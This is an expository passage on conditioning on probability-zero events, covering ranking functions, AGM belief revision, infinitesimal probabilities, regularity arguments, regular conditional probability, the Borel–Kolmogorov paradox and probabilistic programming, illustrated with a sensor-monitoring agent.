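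Kreps and Wilson described a player who, after an unexpected move, turns to a "second most likely hypothesis" about how the others are playing, then to a third if necessary. This account doesn't cover every case. Kreps and Wilson claimed that beliefs based on trembles always match some single conjecture about the opponents' strategies, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) found in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that they need not.

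### Keeping only the order of magnitude

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a simpler version of the ranked list in the 1980s. His ranking function gives each world a whole number that measures how surprising it would be, with 0 for at least one world. A proposition has the rank of the least surprising world in which it is true. The agent disbelieves any proposition whose rank is above 0, and believes a proposition when it disbelieves its negation. To condition on evidence, the agent removes the worlds that the evidence excludes and subtracts the rank of the evidence from the ranks of those that remain.

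Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, illustrate this with an animal called Tweety. Given that Tweety is a bird, their ranks are:

| World | Rank | Rank after learning that Tweety is a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Flies, not a penguin | 0 | excluded |
| Penguin, doesn't fly | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't fly, not a penguin | 2 | excluded |
| Penguin, flies | 4 | 3 |

At first the agent believes that Tweety flies. After learning that Tweety is a penguin, it believes the opposite.

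The agent can accept the news without treating it as certain. If it accepts "penguin" with firmness 1, the world in which Tweety flies and isn't a penguin moves from rank 0 to rank 1, and later evidence can restore it. A lexicographic system doesn't allow this under the conditioning rule above. Once the monitoring agent has conditioned on the error code, N and O have probability zero in every remaining measure, and the agent can't return to them even if the code was a mistake.

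*Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) explains ranks as rough probabilities. If an event's probability is written in terms of a very small number ε, its rank is the power of ε in the largest term. An event with a probability of about ε has rank 1, and one with a probability of about ε² has rank 2. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding ranks, and adding probabilities corresponds to taking the lowest rank.

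This loses information that the monitoring agent needs. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same order of magnitude, so B and T would have the same rank. After the error code both would have rank 0, and the agent would have no view about which was true. Ranks also don't capture how small probabilities accumulate. If failure has rank 1 for each of a thousand parts, then "at least one part has failed" also has rank 1, as it would for any number of parts. Goldszmidt and Pearl accept this in exchange for a system in which an agent that believes two things always believes both together.

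Ranks became popular in artificial intelligence because they suit rules with exceptions. The philosopher Ernest Adams had built a logic of "if" statements on infinitesimal probabilities, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others applied it to everyday generalisations. "Birds normally fly" means that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is within about ε of 1. In terms of ranks, the least surprising flightless bird must be more surprising than the least surprising flying one. Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor, whose 1992 work Halpern cites, also used infinitesimals to study conclusions that new information can overturn.

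A few rules usually leave many rankings possible. System Z, a method that Goldszmidt and Pearl extend, picks the ranking that makes every world as unsurprising as the rules allow. If the rules are consistent, there is exactly one such ranking. Take the rules "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly". An ordinary flying bird has rank 0. A penguin that doesn't fly breaks the rule about birds and has rank 1. A flying penguin must be more surprising than that, so it has rank 2. A program can calculate these ranks from the three rules. The ranking also implies that red birds fly, because no rule distinguishes them from other birds.

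### Belief revision without numbers

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published an influential theory of how to change beliefs, called AGM after their initials. The theory uses no probabilities. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set that includes all their logical consequences, and gives eight conditions for revising the set when news arrives. For example, the agent must accept the news, must remain consistent if the news itself is consistent, and must keep its existing beliefs and add the news if the two don't conflict.

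*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes a later theorem by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon that shows how close this is to a ranked list. A revision method meets the eight conditions exactly when the worlds can be ranked by plausibility so that the agent always ends up believing whatever holds in the most plausible worlds where the news is true.

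But AGM covers only one revision. The agent needs a new ordering before it can handle the next surprise, and the eight conditions barely restrict what that ordering should be. Adnan Darwiche and Pearl later added conditions for sequences of revisions. Ranking functions avoid this problem because conditioning one produces another, which the agent can use for the next revision.

### Where do the fallback measures come from?

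Popper functions left the agent's fallback beliefs almost unconstrained, and the same objection applies to all these systems.

Blume and colleagues offer the partial reply that other people can work out an agent's fallback measures from its choices. Suppose the monitoring agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the sensor is broken and a bet that pays r if someone has tampered with it. Both bets have an expected value of zero under the main measure, so the agent compares their values under the fallback, which are 0.8 and 0.2r. It changes its choice when r passes 4, which reveals that it considers breakage four times as likely as tampering under the fallback. Choices of this kind determine every measure on the list if the measures' supports don't overlap. Otherwise they determine only the main measure, because mixing some of it into a later one changes no decision.

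So the numbers mean something, but they may still be unreasonable. Trembles only move the question to how likely each mistake is. System Z produces an answer, but it depends on the rules that someone wrote and on a policy of treating everything as normal unless a rule requires otherwise. AGM has the same difficulty. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that it gives limited guidance on how to get the necessary preferences from users, data or experts.

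The objection seems correct. One could also raise it against any agent's starting probabilities, but experience usually corrects those. A sensor working normally provides no evidence about whether breakage or tampering is more common, so a bad fallback measure may go unnoticed until the agent needs it.

### One impossible event or many improbable ones

A second objection is that the agent abandons its main measure only when it observes an event of probability zero, however improbable its other observations are. Suppose the main measure assigns probability 0.1 to the door being open each night, independently of other nights, and the sensor reports "door open" for 50 nights in a row. This has probability 10^-50, which Borel considered negligible even on the scale of the cosmos. Because the probability isn't zero, the agent keeps its main measure and remains certain that the sensor is sound.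 Yet a single error code would make it abandon that belief, because error codes have probability zero under the main measure.

Ranking functions can avoid this because ranks add. For example, an agent might give tampering a rank of 5, and each "door open" report a rank of 1 if the sensor is sound and 0 if someone is faking it. After six reports, the sound sensor has rank 6 and tampering still has rank 5, so the agent suspects tampering. This works because a rank of 5 acts like a small positive probability, which enough evidence can overcome.

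Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, keeps ordinary probabilities and adds a threshold. The agent has several theories, each of which is a probability measure, and a weight for each theory. It also has a threshold ε, which here is an ordinary number from 0 up to but not including 1. The rule is as follows:

1. Start with the theory that has the greatest weight.
2. If that theory gave the evidence a probability above ε, keep it and condition as usual.
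3. Otherwise, multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave the evidence. Adopt the theory with the highest result, and condition that one.

The working-paper version, Ortoleva (2010), gives the example of an investor who relies on one economic model, which assigns a tiny but positive probability to a financial crisis. When the crisis comes, the investor asks whether the model was the right one to use, rather than just updating it.

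We can apply the rule to the sensor with a threshold of 0.005. The agent gives weight 0.99 to the theory that the sensor is sound and 0.01 to the theory that an intruder is making it report "door open" every night. Two such reports have probability 0.01 under the first theory, so the agent keeps it. Three have probability 0.001, which is below the threshold, so the agent compares scores. The first theory has a score of 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 and the tampering theory has a score of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the agent switches to the tampering theory.

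A low probability makes the agent reconsider its theory, but not necessarily switch. Any particular long record is improbable, like any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards. If the sensor is sound, a particular 30-night record with three open nights has a probability of about 0.00006, which is also below the threshold, so the agent reconsiders. But the tampering theory gives that record probability zero, so the agent keeps the theory it already had.

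Even with ε set to zero, the rule can violate the chain rule of probability, as Dominiak and colleagues show with a coin. The main theory, with weight 1/2, allows only heads and tails. Theory 1, with weight 1/3, is that the coin lands on a normal edge with probability 7/8 or a worn edge with probability 1/8. Theory 2, with weight 1/6, is that it lands on one of two marked spots. If the agent learns only that the coin didn't land heads or tails, it adopts theory 1, because 1/3 is greater than 1/6, and gives the worn edge probability 1/8. If it also learns that the coin didn't land on the normal edge, theory 1's score falls to 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24, below theory 2's 1/6. The agent then adopts theory 2, which gives the worn edge probability zero. The chain rule would require 1/8 to equal 0 × 1/8, where the second 1/8 is theory 1's probability that the coin misses the normal edge.

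Dominiak and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent goes down a fixed list of measures and stops at the first one that gives the evidence a probability above ε. This obeys the chain rule when ε is zero. A positive ε again allows the agent to abandon a theory that the evidence has made improbable but not impossible.

Any such switch departs from Bayes' rule, so an opponent may be able to offer the agent a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that these losses are small if the agent rarely switches. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that some other ways of updating can do better than Bayes' rule when the agent's model is wrong.

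An agent could also avoid the threshold by using all its theories at once, in proportion to their weights. In the sensor example, three "door open" reports would raise the probability of tampering from 0.01 to 0.01/0.01099, or about 0.91, by the ratio formula alone. Ortoleva acknowledges that averaging over theories is the standard approach, but replies that people often work with one theory at a time because building and comparing models takes effort. For a designer who can already list and weigh the theories, averaging seems better, though it still gives no answer when every theory assigns the evidence probability zero.

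## Can infinitesimals keep every probability above zero?

An agent would need fallback measures less if it never gave probability zero to anything possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended this policy and named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it one chance in a million can change their mind when astronauts come back with samples of cheese, but someone who gives it no chance can't.

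Philosophers use the term "regularity" for the requirement that every possible event have a probability above zero. Real-valued probabilities can't always meet it, so some philosophers have proposed using infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number.

### The case for regularity

*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) examines two arguments that the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms made in 1980. The first is that an agent should be able to learn anything it considers possible, so if it learns by the ratio formula, it must give each of those possibilities a positive probability. The second is that an agent that initially gives a hypothesis zero probability will never believe it, whatever the evidence.

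Another argument concerns decisions. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, consider a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. If each ticket has probability zero of winning, its expected value is zero however large the prize, so an agent should be indifferent to having one. That seems wrong, as does the implication that a ticket which might win is no more probable than a contradiction, such as rain and no rain at the same place and time.

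Easwaran replies that the arguments from learning and stubbornness both assume the ratio formula. With Popper functions, for example, an agent can condition on an event of probability zero, and doing so can raise a hypothesis's probability above zero. The arguments therefore show only that an agent needs some way to update on any evidence it considers possible. Easwaran also thinks that a probability model can distinguish possible events from impossible ones without assigning them different probabilities, because the model includes a set of outcomes. The event "ticket 1 wins" contains an outcome, whereas a contradiction contains none. An agent can also prefer a bet on tickets 1 and 2 to a bet on ticket 1 alone, because the first bet wins whenever the second does, and also when ticket 2 wins.

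Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to proposals of this kind. They correctly rank possible events above impossible ones, but Thong argues that they fail in other cases. The case for regularity is therefore strongest for an agent that wants a single set of numbers to record every difference in probability, and weaker for one that is willing to keep other information alongside its numbers.

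### Why real numbers are not enough

Regularity is easy to satisfy with finitely many outcomes, and possible with countably many. For example, a lottery can give ticket 1 probability 1/2, ticket 2 probability 1/4, ticket 3 probability 1/8 and so on. Every ticket then has a positive probability and the total is 1, but the lottery isn't fair.

When there are uncountably many outcomes, they can't all have probabilities above zero, even if the probabilities are unequal. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever. There are uncountably many possible sequences of heads and tails, and no two can both occur. The counting argument for the dart works for any collection of disjoint events, so only countably many of these sequences can have positive probability, and the uncountably many others have probability zero.

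That argument relies on the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that every positive real number is greater than 1/n for some whole number n. A number system with infinitesimals lacks this property, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

### Adding one infinitesimal

Leibniz and Newton reasoned with infinitely small quantities in the seventeenth century, and Abraham Robinson made this reasoning rigorous in the 1960s. Halpern describes the smallest system that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal, ε, and allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It contains many other numbers, including 3ε, 1 − ε, ε², and 1/ε, which is larger than every real number. Higher powers of ε are infinitely smaller than lower ones, so 1,000,000ε² is less than 0.001ε.

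Any number in this system that lies between two real numbers has a single closest real number, called its standard part. The standard part of 0.2 + 5ε is 0.2, and the standard part of 3ε is 0.

A nonstandard probability measure follows the usual rules but can take values from a system like this. Its addition rule covers finitely many disjoint events, and extending it to infinitely many is difficult because the usual definition of an infinite sum no longer works. For example, the sums ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on stay below every positive real number, but there is no smallest number above them all, so they have no limit in the ordinary sense.

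In the sensor example, the designer can combine the main measure and the fallback into one, multiplying the main measure by 1 − ε and the fallback by ε:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| N (sound, shut) | 0.9(1 − ε) |
| O (sound, open) | 0.1(1 − ε) |
| B (broken) | 0.8ε |
| T (tampered with) | 0.2ε |

These add up to 1, and none is zero. The error code leaves B and T, so the ratio formula gives

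P(T given error code) = 0.2ε / (0.8ε + 0.2ε) = 0.2ε / ε = 0.2.

The ε cancels, so the answer is exactly 0.2 whichever infinitesimal the designer used.

The report "door open" leaves only O and T possible, with a total probability of 0.1(1 − ε) + 0.2ε, or 0.1 + 0.1ε. The probability of tampering is then 0.2ε / (0.1 + 0.1ε), which is slightly less than 2ε. Its standard part is zero, so for most purposes the agent will act as if the sensor is sound. But the agent hasn't ruled out tampering, and a later observation that excludes O would leave T with probability 1.

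Conditioning on the error code still reduces the probabilities of N and O to zero, so this agent, like one with a ranked list, can't recover if the code is mistaken. Easwaran doesn't count these zeros as a violation of regularity if the agent is now certain of the code, because N and O are no longer possible from the agent's point of view.

### A tiny prior and an infinitesimal one

An infinitesimal probability responds to evidence differently from one that is merely very small. The difference is easiest to see with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

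Suppose every observation has a likelihood ratio of 10:

| Observations | Odds starting at one in a million | Odds starting at ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | ε |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000ε |
| 6 | 1 | 1,000,000ε |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000ε |

The first agent reaches even odds after six observations and is almost certain that the hypothesis is true after nine. The second agent's odds also grow tenfold with each observation, but they stay below every positive real number after any finite number of observations.

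Easwaran gives a general argument that a hypothesis with infinitesimal probability can become probable only when the agent learns something that itself had infinitesimal probability. For any hypothesis A and evidence B, P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(A and B), which can't exceed P(A). If the evidence has a probability of 0.001 and raises A to 0.5, for example, then A must have started at 0.0005 or more. A hypothesis that starts at zero likewise can't become probable through evidence of positive probability, so infinitesimals don't remove the stubbornness that Lewis and Skyrms complained about.

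The monitoring agent therefore keeps trusting its sensor after it reports "door open" 50 nights in a row, just as it did with a ranked list. If the prior probability of tampering is 0.2ε, the reports raise the odds of tampering to about 2 × 10^49 × ε, which is still infinitesimal.

The same problem arises with Lindley's astronauts. Even if the moon is rock, they might return with samples of cheese as a joke, so the samples have some positive probability. An infinitesimal prior that the moon is made of cheese would leave us as unmoved by the samples as a prior of zero. Cromwell's rule, as Lindley intended it, therefore requires a positive real probability. A designer who wants ordinary evidence to be able to change an agent's mind should give the hypothesis a small positive real probability, and reserve infinitesimals for hypotheses that only an error code should make the agent consider.

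### Williamson's endless run of heads

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals can't save regularity even in principle. The argument concerns a fair coin that someone tosses once a second forever:

1. The first toss is independent of the others, so the probability of heads on every toss is half the probability of heads on every toss from the second onwards.
2. The tosses from the second onwards are themselves an endless series of fair tosses, exactly like the whole series. The two runs of heads should therefore be equally probable.
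3. If x is that probability, then x = x/2, so x = 0. Infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic, so x can't be an infinitesimal.
4. An endless run of heads is possible, so a possible event has probability zero.

Benci and colleagues accept the first premise but reject the second. Their reason is that only one sequence has heads on every toss, while two have heads from the second toss onwards, since the first toss can be heads or tails. If all sequences are equally probable, heads from the second toss onwards is twice as probable as heads on every toss.

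We could instead start counting at the second toss. In this new model, an endless run of heads from the second toss is a single sequence, with the same probability that an endless run from the first toss had in the original model. Benci and colleagues say that Williamson's argument takes one value from each model and treats them as if they came from the same one, but no single model makes the two events equally probable.

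Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, also denies that the two events have the same structure. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Howson concludes that a corrected version of the argument does not refute regularity. Instead, a basic property of shifts fails, namely that we can renumber the tosses to start one place later without changing any probabilities, as we can in ordinary probability theory.

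In *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, Parker defends Williamson against Howson. Parker argues that the structural mismatch Howson points to is between the sets that represent the events, whereas Williamson's premise was about the physical processes, which do seem exactly alike. It would be odd if the chance of endless heads from noon onwards depended on whether someone had also tossed the coin a second before noon.

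A similar argument uses a spinner on a circle. Suppose we mark a point on the circle, then keep marking points forever, each one radius further around the edge than the last. The points never repeat, because the circumference is not a rational multiple of the radius. Rotating the whole set by one step moves each point to the next, so the rotated set contains every point except the first. If rotation doesn't change probabilities, the two sets are equally probable, so the first point must have probability zero.

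Benci and colleagues give the same diagnosis as for the coin, but it seems less convincing here. Both sets of points are on the same circle, so nobody has changed the starting point of a count. Someone who keeps regularity has to say that a fair spinner slightly favours one set over an exact rotated copy of it. Popper functions can avoid this on a circle, because they can assign the first point probability zero even given that the spinner landed in the original set.

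These arguments show that an agent can't have both regularity and perfect symmetry in such cases, but not that regularity is the one to give up. Although the probabilities differ only by an infinitesimal, the loss of symmetry matters to an agent that conditions on events of infinitesimal probability. Such an agent relies on the ratios between these probabilities, and in the coin example one is twice the other.

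### More possibilities than numbers

Pruss has argued that any system of numbers is too small for regularity when there are more possible outcomes than numbers in the system. Suppose we put the outcomes in order and, for each one, take the set of all outcomes before it. Each set contains all the earlier sets and at least one extra outcome. Under regularity that extra outcome has a positive probability, so the larger set must have a higher probability. Every set therefore needs a different number, and there aren't enough numbers. Hájek thought this result "clinches the case" against regularity.

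Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts Pruss's proof but not the conclusion. Pruss fixes the numbers first and then looks for a set of outcomes that is too large for them. Hofweber says we should choose the numbers after we know what we want to measure, as we do when we measure the sizes of collections. The natural numbers work for finite collections, even though none of them gives the size of the collection of all natural numbers.

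For any set of outcomes, there is a number system with infinitesimals that is large enough for a regular probability measure. Moreover, for any real-valued measure, there is a regular one that differs from it by at most an infinitesimal on every event to which the original gives a probability. Hájek objects that a theory that lets the number system vary would look very different from Kolmogorov's. Hofweber replies that if we require only finite additivity, we need only replace "a real number" in the axioms with "a number from a suitable system".

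Hofweber's answer seems right. An agent needs only enough numbers for the possibilities it considers, though it may have to move to a larger number system if it later considers many more. The objection would matter to someone who wanted one set of numbers for every possible problem.

### Which infinitesimal?

Pruss and Easwaran both object that nothing could settle why an agent gives an event one infinitesimal probability rather than another.

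Pruss makes the objection precise by splitting every probability into its standard part and an infinitesimal remainder, then multiplying all the remainders by the same positive real number. The result is still a probability measure and ranks all events in the same order. An agent whose payoffs are real numbers makes the same choices, and its conditional probabilities change by an infinitesimal at most. In the sensor example, doubling the remainders gives B a probability of 1.6ε and T a probability of 0.4ε. Tampering still has probability 0.4ε/2ε = 0.2 after the error code.

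Easwaran concludes that infinitesimals have too much structure to represent an agent's beliefs faithfully, because they add distinctions that the beliefs don't contain. This is harmless for the monitoring agent, because the size of ε makes no difference. However, the four-to-one ratio between B and T does matter, and using infinitesimals doesn't determine it.

The choice matters more when there are infinitely many outcomes. To find the probability that an even ticket wins the whole-number lottery, we can look at the first n tickets and let n grow. Exactly half of these tickets are even if n is even, and slightly fewer than half are if n is odd. To extend this to the infinite lottery, we have to decide whether the total number of tickets behaves like an even number or an odd one. The theory that Benci and colleagues defend settles this with an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which properties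 of finite samples carry over to the infinite case. Depending on the ultrafilter, an agent is either indifferent between betting on even and odd or prefers odd.

The differences can also be large. Whole numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 91% of the numbers up to 999, about 9% of those up to 9,999, and about 91% of those up to 99,999. The proportion never converges, so different ultrafilters can give this set very different probabilities. Benci and colleagues acknowledge that for some sets the standard part can be any rational number between 0 and 1.

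They reply that ordinary probability theory involves an arbitrary choice too, since it often has to leave some sets without a probability and doesn't determine which. They also suggest relying only on what is true in every suitable measure. For example, every such measure gives ticket 1 a probability of exactly 1/3 of winning, given that the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3.

This is a reasonable way to avoid arbitrary conclusions, but it gives up some of the precision that made infinitesimals attractive. The measures taken together don't determine whether an even ticket is as likely to win as an odd one. They agree only that the probability of an even ticket is within an infinitesimal of 1/2, and a real-valued measure that is merely finitely additive can give it 1/2 without infinitesimals.

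## What does regular conditional probability say about continuous evidence?

Statisticians routinely condition on exact measurements, usually without fallback measures or infinitesimals. They use a method from Kolmogorov's 1933 book, which conditions on a variable instead of a single event. With a thermometer, for example, we look for a rule that specifies what to believe given each possible reading, and we judge the rule as a whole rather than its answer for a single reading such as 20.3 degrees.

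### From one event to a whole variable

Suppose 30% of mornings are cloudy, and it rains after 60% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. The overall probability of rain is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, which is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how common each kind of morning is.

Kolmogorov made this averaging a requirement. Conditional probabilities given a variable are acceptable if they average back to the original probabilities, with an integral replacing the sum when the variable is continuous. Myrvold's example of two balls on a table meets this requirement. If the first ball is x metres from the left edge, the second lands to its left with probability x. Integrating x over any range of positions gives the right probability that the first ball lands in that range and the second lands to its left. We never divide by zero because we never test the rule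 at a single position.

A regular conditional probability given a variable V supplies a function P(· given V = v) for each value v, and meets three conditions:

1. For each v, the function is a countably additive probability measure.
2. For each event A, P(A given V = v) depends on v in a way that lets us integrate it.
3. For each event A and each set C of values, the integral of P(A given V = v) over C, weighted by the probabilities of the values, equals P(A and V is in C).

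Easwaran doesn't know where the "regular" in "regular conditional probability" comes from, but it is unrelated to the requirement that every possibility have positive probability.

A disintegration is a family of this kind in which the measure for v also gives probability 1 to the outcomes where V equals v, except perhaps for a set of values with total probability zero. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, explains it as running a random process in reverse. We first draw a value of V, then an outcome from the measure for that value, and the results have the same distribution as the original process.

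Such a family always exists when finitely many real-valued variables describe the outcomes, as they do in most scientific models. Easwaran mentions an exception, in which we also assign a probability to a set H of points on the dart's line that is so irregular it has no length. Suppose H gets half the probability of every stretch of the line. For the conditional probabilities to average correctly, H must then have probability 1/2 given almost every exact landing point. But the landing point settles whether the dart is in H, so the probability should be 0 or 1.

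Easwaran argues that a finite mind never meets such cases. A language has only countably many sentences, so we can number them and add 1/2 if the first is true, 1/4 if the second is true, 1/8 if the third is true, and so on. The total is a single real number that encodes which sentences are true, and conditional probabilities exist for models built on one such variable.

The three conditions don't quite determine the family. In the ball example, we could change the answer for x = 0.3 from 0.3 to 0.9 without changing any integral, because a single point contributes nothing. We could do the same for any set of values with probability zero, but not for a set with positive probability. If one family gave A a higher probability than another did throughout such a set, their averages over it would differ, and they couldn't both satisfy the conditions.

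Strictly speaking, the theory doesn't determine what to believe given that x is exactly 0.3. We can often fill the gap by requiring continuity. If the original measure has a continuous density, that density is unique, and we can calculate the conditional probabilities from it. This gives 0.3 for the ball, as expected. However, Easwaran sees no good reason to think that a continuous density always exists.

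### One circle, three answers

Continuity determines the conditional probability only after we have chosen a variable to condition on. Joseph Bertrand noticed this difficulty, now called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in 1889, and Kolmogorov explained it in his book.

Suppose we pick a random point on a globe, with equal areas equally probable, and learn that it lies on a particular great circle (one that cuts the globe into equal halves). Intuitively, arcs of equal length on this circle should be equally probable.

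Let x be the point's longitude, from −π to π, and y its latitude, from −π/2 to π/2. The joint density is (cos y)/4π. The cosine appears because circles of latitude shrink towards the poles. The circle at 60 degrees north is half as long as the equator.

To condition on longitude, we divide the joint density by its integral along a meridian, the line from pole to pole at that longitude. The integral is 1/(2π), so the conditional density at latitude y is (cos y)/2, which is highest at the equator and falls to zero at the poles. To condition on latitude 0, we divide the joint density there, 1/(4π), by its integral around the equator, 1/2. The resulting conditional density is uniform around the equator, at 1/(2π).

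But any great circle can be an equator or a pair of opposite meridians, depending on where we put the poles. Take two opposite points on the circle and the arcs within 30 degrees of them, which make up a third of its length. Their probability depends on how we draw the map:

| Role of the circle | Probability of the two arcs |
|---|---|
| Equator | 1/3 |
| Pair of meridians, with the two points on the equator | 1/2 |
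| Pair of meridians, with the two points at the poles | about 0.13 |

We can see why by imagining measurements with a tiny error. If we know the longitude almost exactly, the possible points form a thin wedge, like a segment of an orange, that is widest at the equator. If we know the latitude is almost exactly 0, the possible points form a band of constant width around the equator.

Kolmogorov concluded that conditional probability given an isolated event of probability zero is "inadmissible". The circle has a conditional distribution only as part of a family of circles.

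This also explains why the appeal to symmetry fails. Every rotation leaves the globe unchanged, but a rotation along one meridian carries most of the other meridians to circles that aren't meridians. Once the problem includes the family of circles, symmetry is no longer a reason to expect equal arcs to be equally probable.

### Equal by subtraction or by division

Easwaran mentions a cleaner example from a textbook by Patrick Billingsley. X and Y are independent standard normal variables, so each follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2). We learn that X = Y and want the distribution of X.

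One way to learn that X = Y is to observe that the difference D = X − Y is 0. If we describe each outcome by x and d, then y = x − d. A small change in d moves y by the same amount whatever x is, so the joint density needs no correction. Setting y = x in the joint density gives a density for X proportional to exp(−x²).

Another way is to observe that the ratio R = X/Y is 1. Since y = x/r, a small change in r near 1 changes y by about |x| times as much. The density therefore gains a factor of |x| and becomes proportional to |x| exp(−x²).

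| | Difference is 0 | Ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of X at 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Probability that X is within 0.1 of 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Probability that X is more than 1 from 0 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The difference is 0 exactly when the ratio is 1, except when Y is 0, which has probability zero. The two distributions are still very different, and each is correct for its own variable.

The ambiguity disappears for a real instrument because each reading has positive probability, so the ordinary ratio formula for conditional probability applies. Suppose X and Y are voltages, and one meter shows their difference and another their ratio, each to within 0.001. If the first meter reads 0, the density of X is almost exactly proportional to exp(−x²). If the second reads 1, it is almost exactly proportional to |x| exp(−x²). Large voltages are more likely in the second case because a ratio near 1 allows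 larger differences between large voltages than between small ones.

### Can one event have one answer?

The possible values of a variable form a partition, a set of events exactly one of which must happen. Easwaran argues that conditional probability must depend on the partition as well as on the two events. Otherwise, the averaging requirement must fail somewhere.

The three answers for one circle don't prove this, because we can change the answer for a single circle without changing any average. Easwaran describes a way to give every great circle one answer that averages correctly over the meridians, wherever we put the poles. It uses the axiom of choice and a further assumption about infinite sets. We order all the points on the globe so that every circle has an earliest point, then treat each circle as a pair of meridians with a pole at that point. For any choice of poles, the circles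 with the wrong answer have total probability zero. But the result is highly asymmetrical, and the method doesn't work for circles of latitude.

The general argument starts from the fair lottery over the whole numbers, in which the winner is even with probability 1/2. We can sort the numbers into groups of three, such as {1, 0, 2}, {3, 4, 6} and {5, 8, 10}, each with the next odd number and the next two even ones. Every number is in exactly one group, and given that the winner is in a particular group, it is even with probability 2/3.

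An agent with these beliefs knows that its probability for "even" will rise from 1/2 to 2/3 when it learns the group, whichever group it is. An opponent can therefore pay the agent 50 cents now for a bet that returns $1 on "even", then sell it back for 67 cents once the agent has learned the group. The agent loses 17 cents whatever happens.

This lottery violates countable additivity. Hill and Lane proved in 1985 that, with countably many outcomes, every such violation leads to a failure of this kind. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane later extended the result to larger collections. The dart's distribution is countably additive, but each of its uncountably many points has probability zero, though together they have probability 1. If every pair of events has a single conditional probability, averaging must therefore fail in some partition.

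These proofs regroup outcomes into new partitions and assume that P(A given B) is the same whichever partition B belongs to. Easwaran drops that assumption, so averaging can hold within each partition separately. Popper functions keep one value for each pair of events, but averaging fails in some partitions.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld prefer to keep a single value for the conditional probability. They call the partition-dependent approach "unacceptable from the point of view of the statistician", who may learn only that two quantities are equal and must then draw conclusions from that.

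Easwaran replies that evidence from an experiment always comes from a partition, and that people make mistakes when they ignore it. Suppose two of three prisoners will die in the morning, and prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3 wrongly concludes that the chance of surviving has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, because only two possible survivors remain. The guard's possible answers form a partition, but "prisoner 1 will die" and "prisoner 2 will die" don't, since both may be true. If prisoner 2 is the survivor (probability 1/3), the guard has to name prisoner 1. If prisoner 3 is the survivor (also probability 1/3), the guard names prisoner 1 half the time, so the probability that prisoner 3 survives and the guard names prisoner 1 is 1/6. Prisoner 3's chance of surviving, given the guard's answer, is therefore (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3),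 which is still 1/3.

The example shows that it matters how information arrives, but it doesn't quite show that we need partitions. "The guard names prisoner 1" and "prisoner 1 will die" are different events, and the ratio formula gives the right answer if we condition on the first. A defender of single values could treat the voltages the same way by including the choice of meter in the description of each outcome. "The difference meter reads 0" and "the ratio meter reads 1" would then be different events and could have different conditional probabilities.

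So the two sides may disagree less about practice than about theory. Both can say that an agent needs to know which meter it used. The dispute matters most when the agent learns that the voltages are equal but doesn't know how anyone found out. In that case, Easwaran's approach gives no answer until the agent assumes something about the source. That seems right, because the two meters support different conclusions.

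### What happens in software

The same problem arises in probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and Pyro. A program in these languages defines a model by drawing random quantities, and it records data with "observe" statements. The simplest inference method runs the program many times and takes a weighted average of the results. For discrete data, each run's weight is the probability of the data in that run. That probability is zero for continuous data, so most languages use the density instead.

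Saad shows how this can fail with a small example. X is standard normal, and we observe that X² = 4. X must be 2 or −2, and by symmetry each has probability 1/2. The density rule instead divides the density of X at 2, about 0.054, by the density of X² at 4, about 0.027. This gives each outcome a "probability" of 2, for a total of 4.

The rule leaves out a correction like the |x| in the ratio example. Near 2 and −2, X² changes four times as fast as X, so we should also divide by 4, which gives 1/2 each. In practice, users don't see the impossible probabilities. Some systems give every run a weight of zero, because a random draw essentially never hits 2 or −2 exactly. Others require the user to add artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model.

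*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) describes an error that is easier to miss. A program draws a person's height from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.7 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. It then tosses a coin, and on heads it records a measurement of 2 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. In the language Anglican, the estimated average height was about 1.81 metres. When Jacobs rewrote the program in centimetres, the estimate was about 170 instead of 181.

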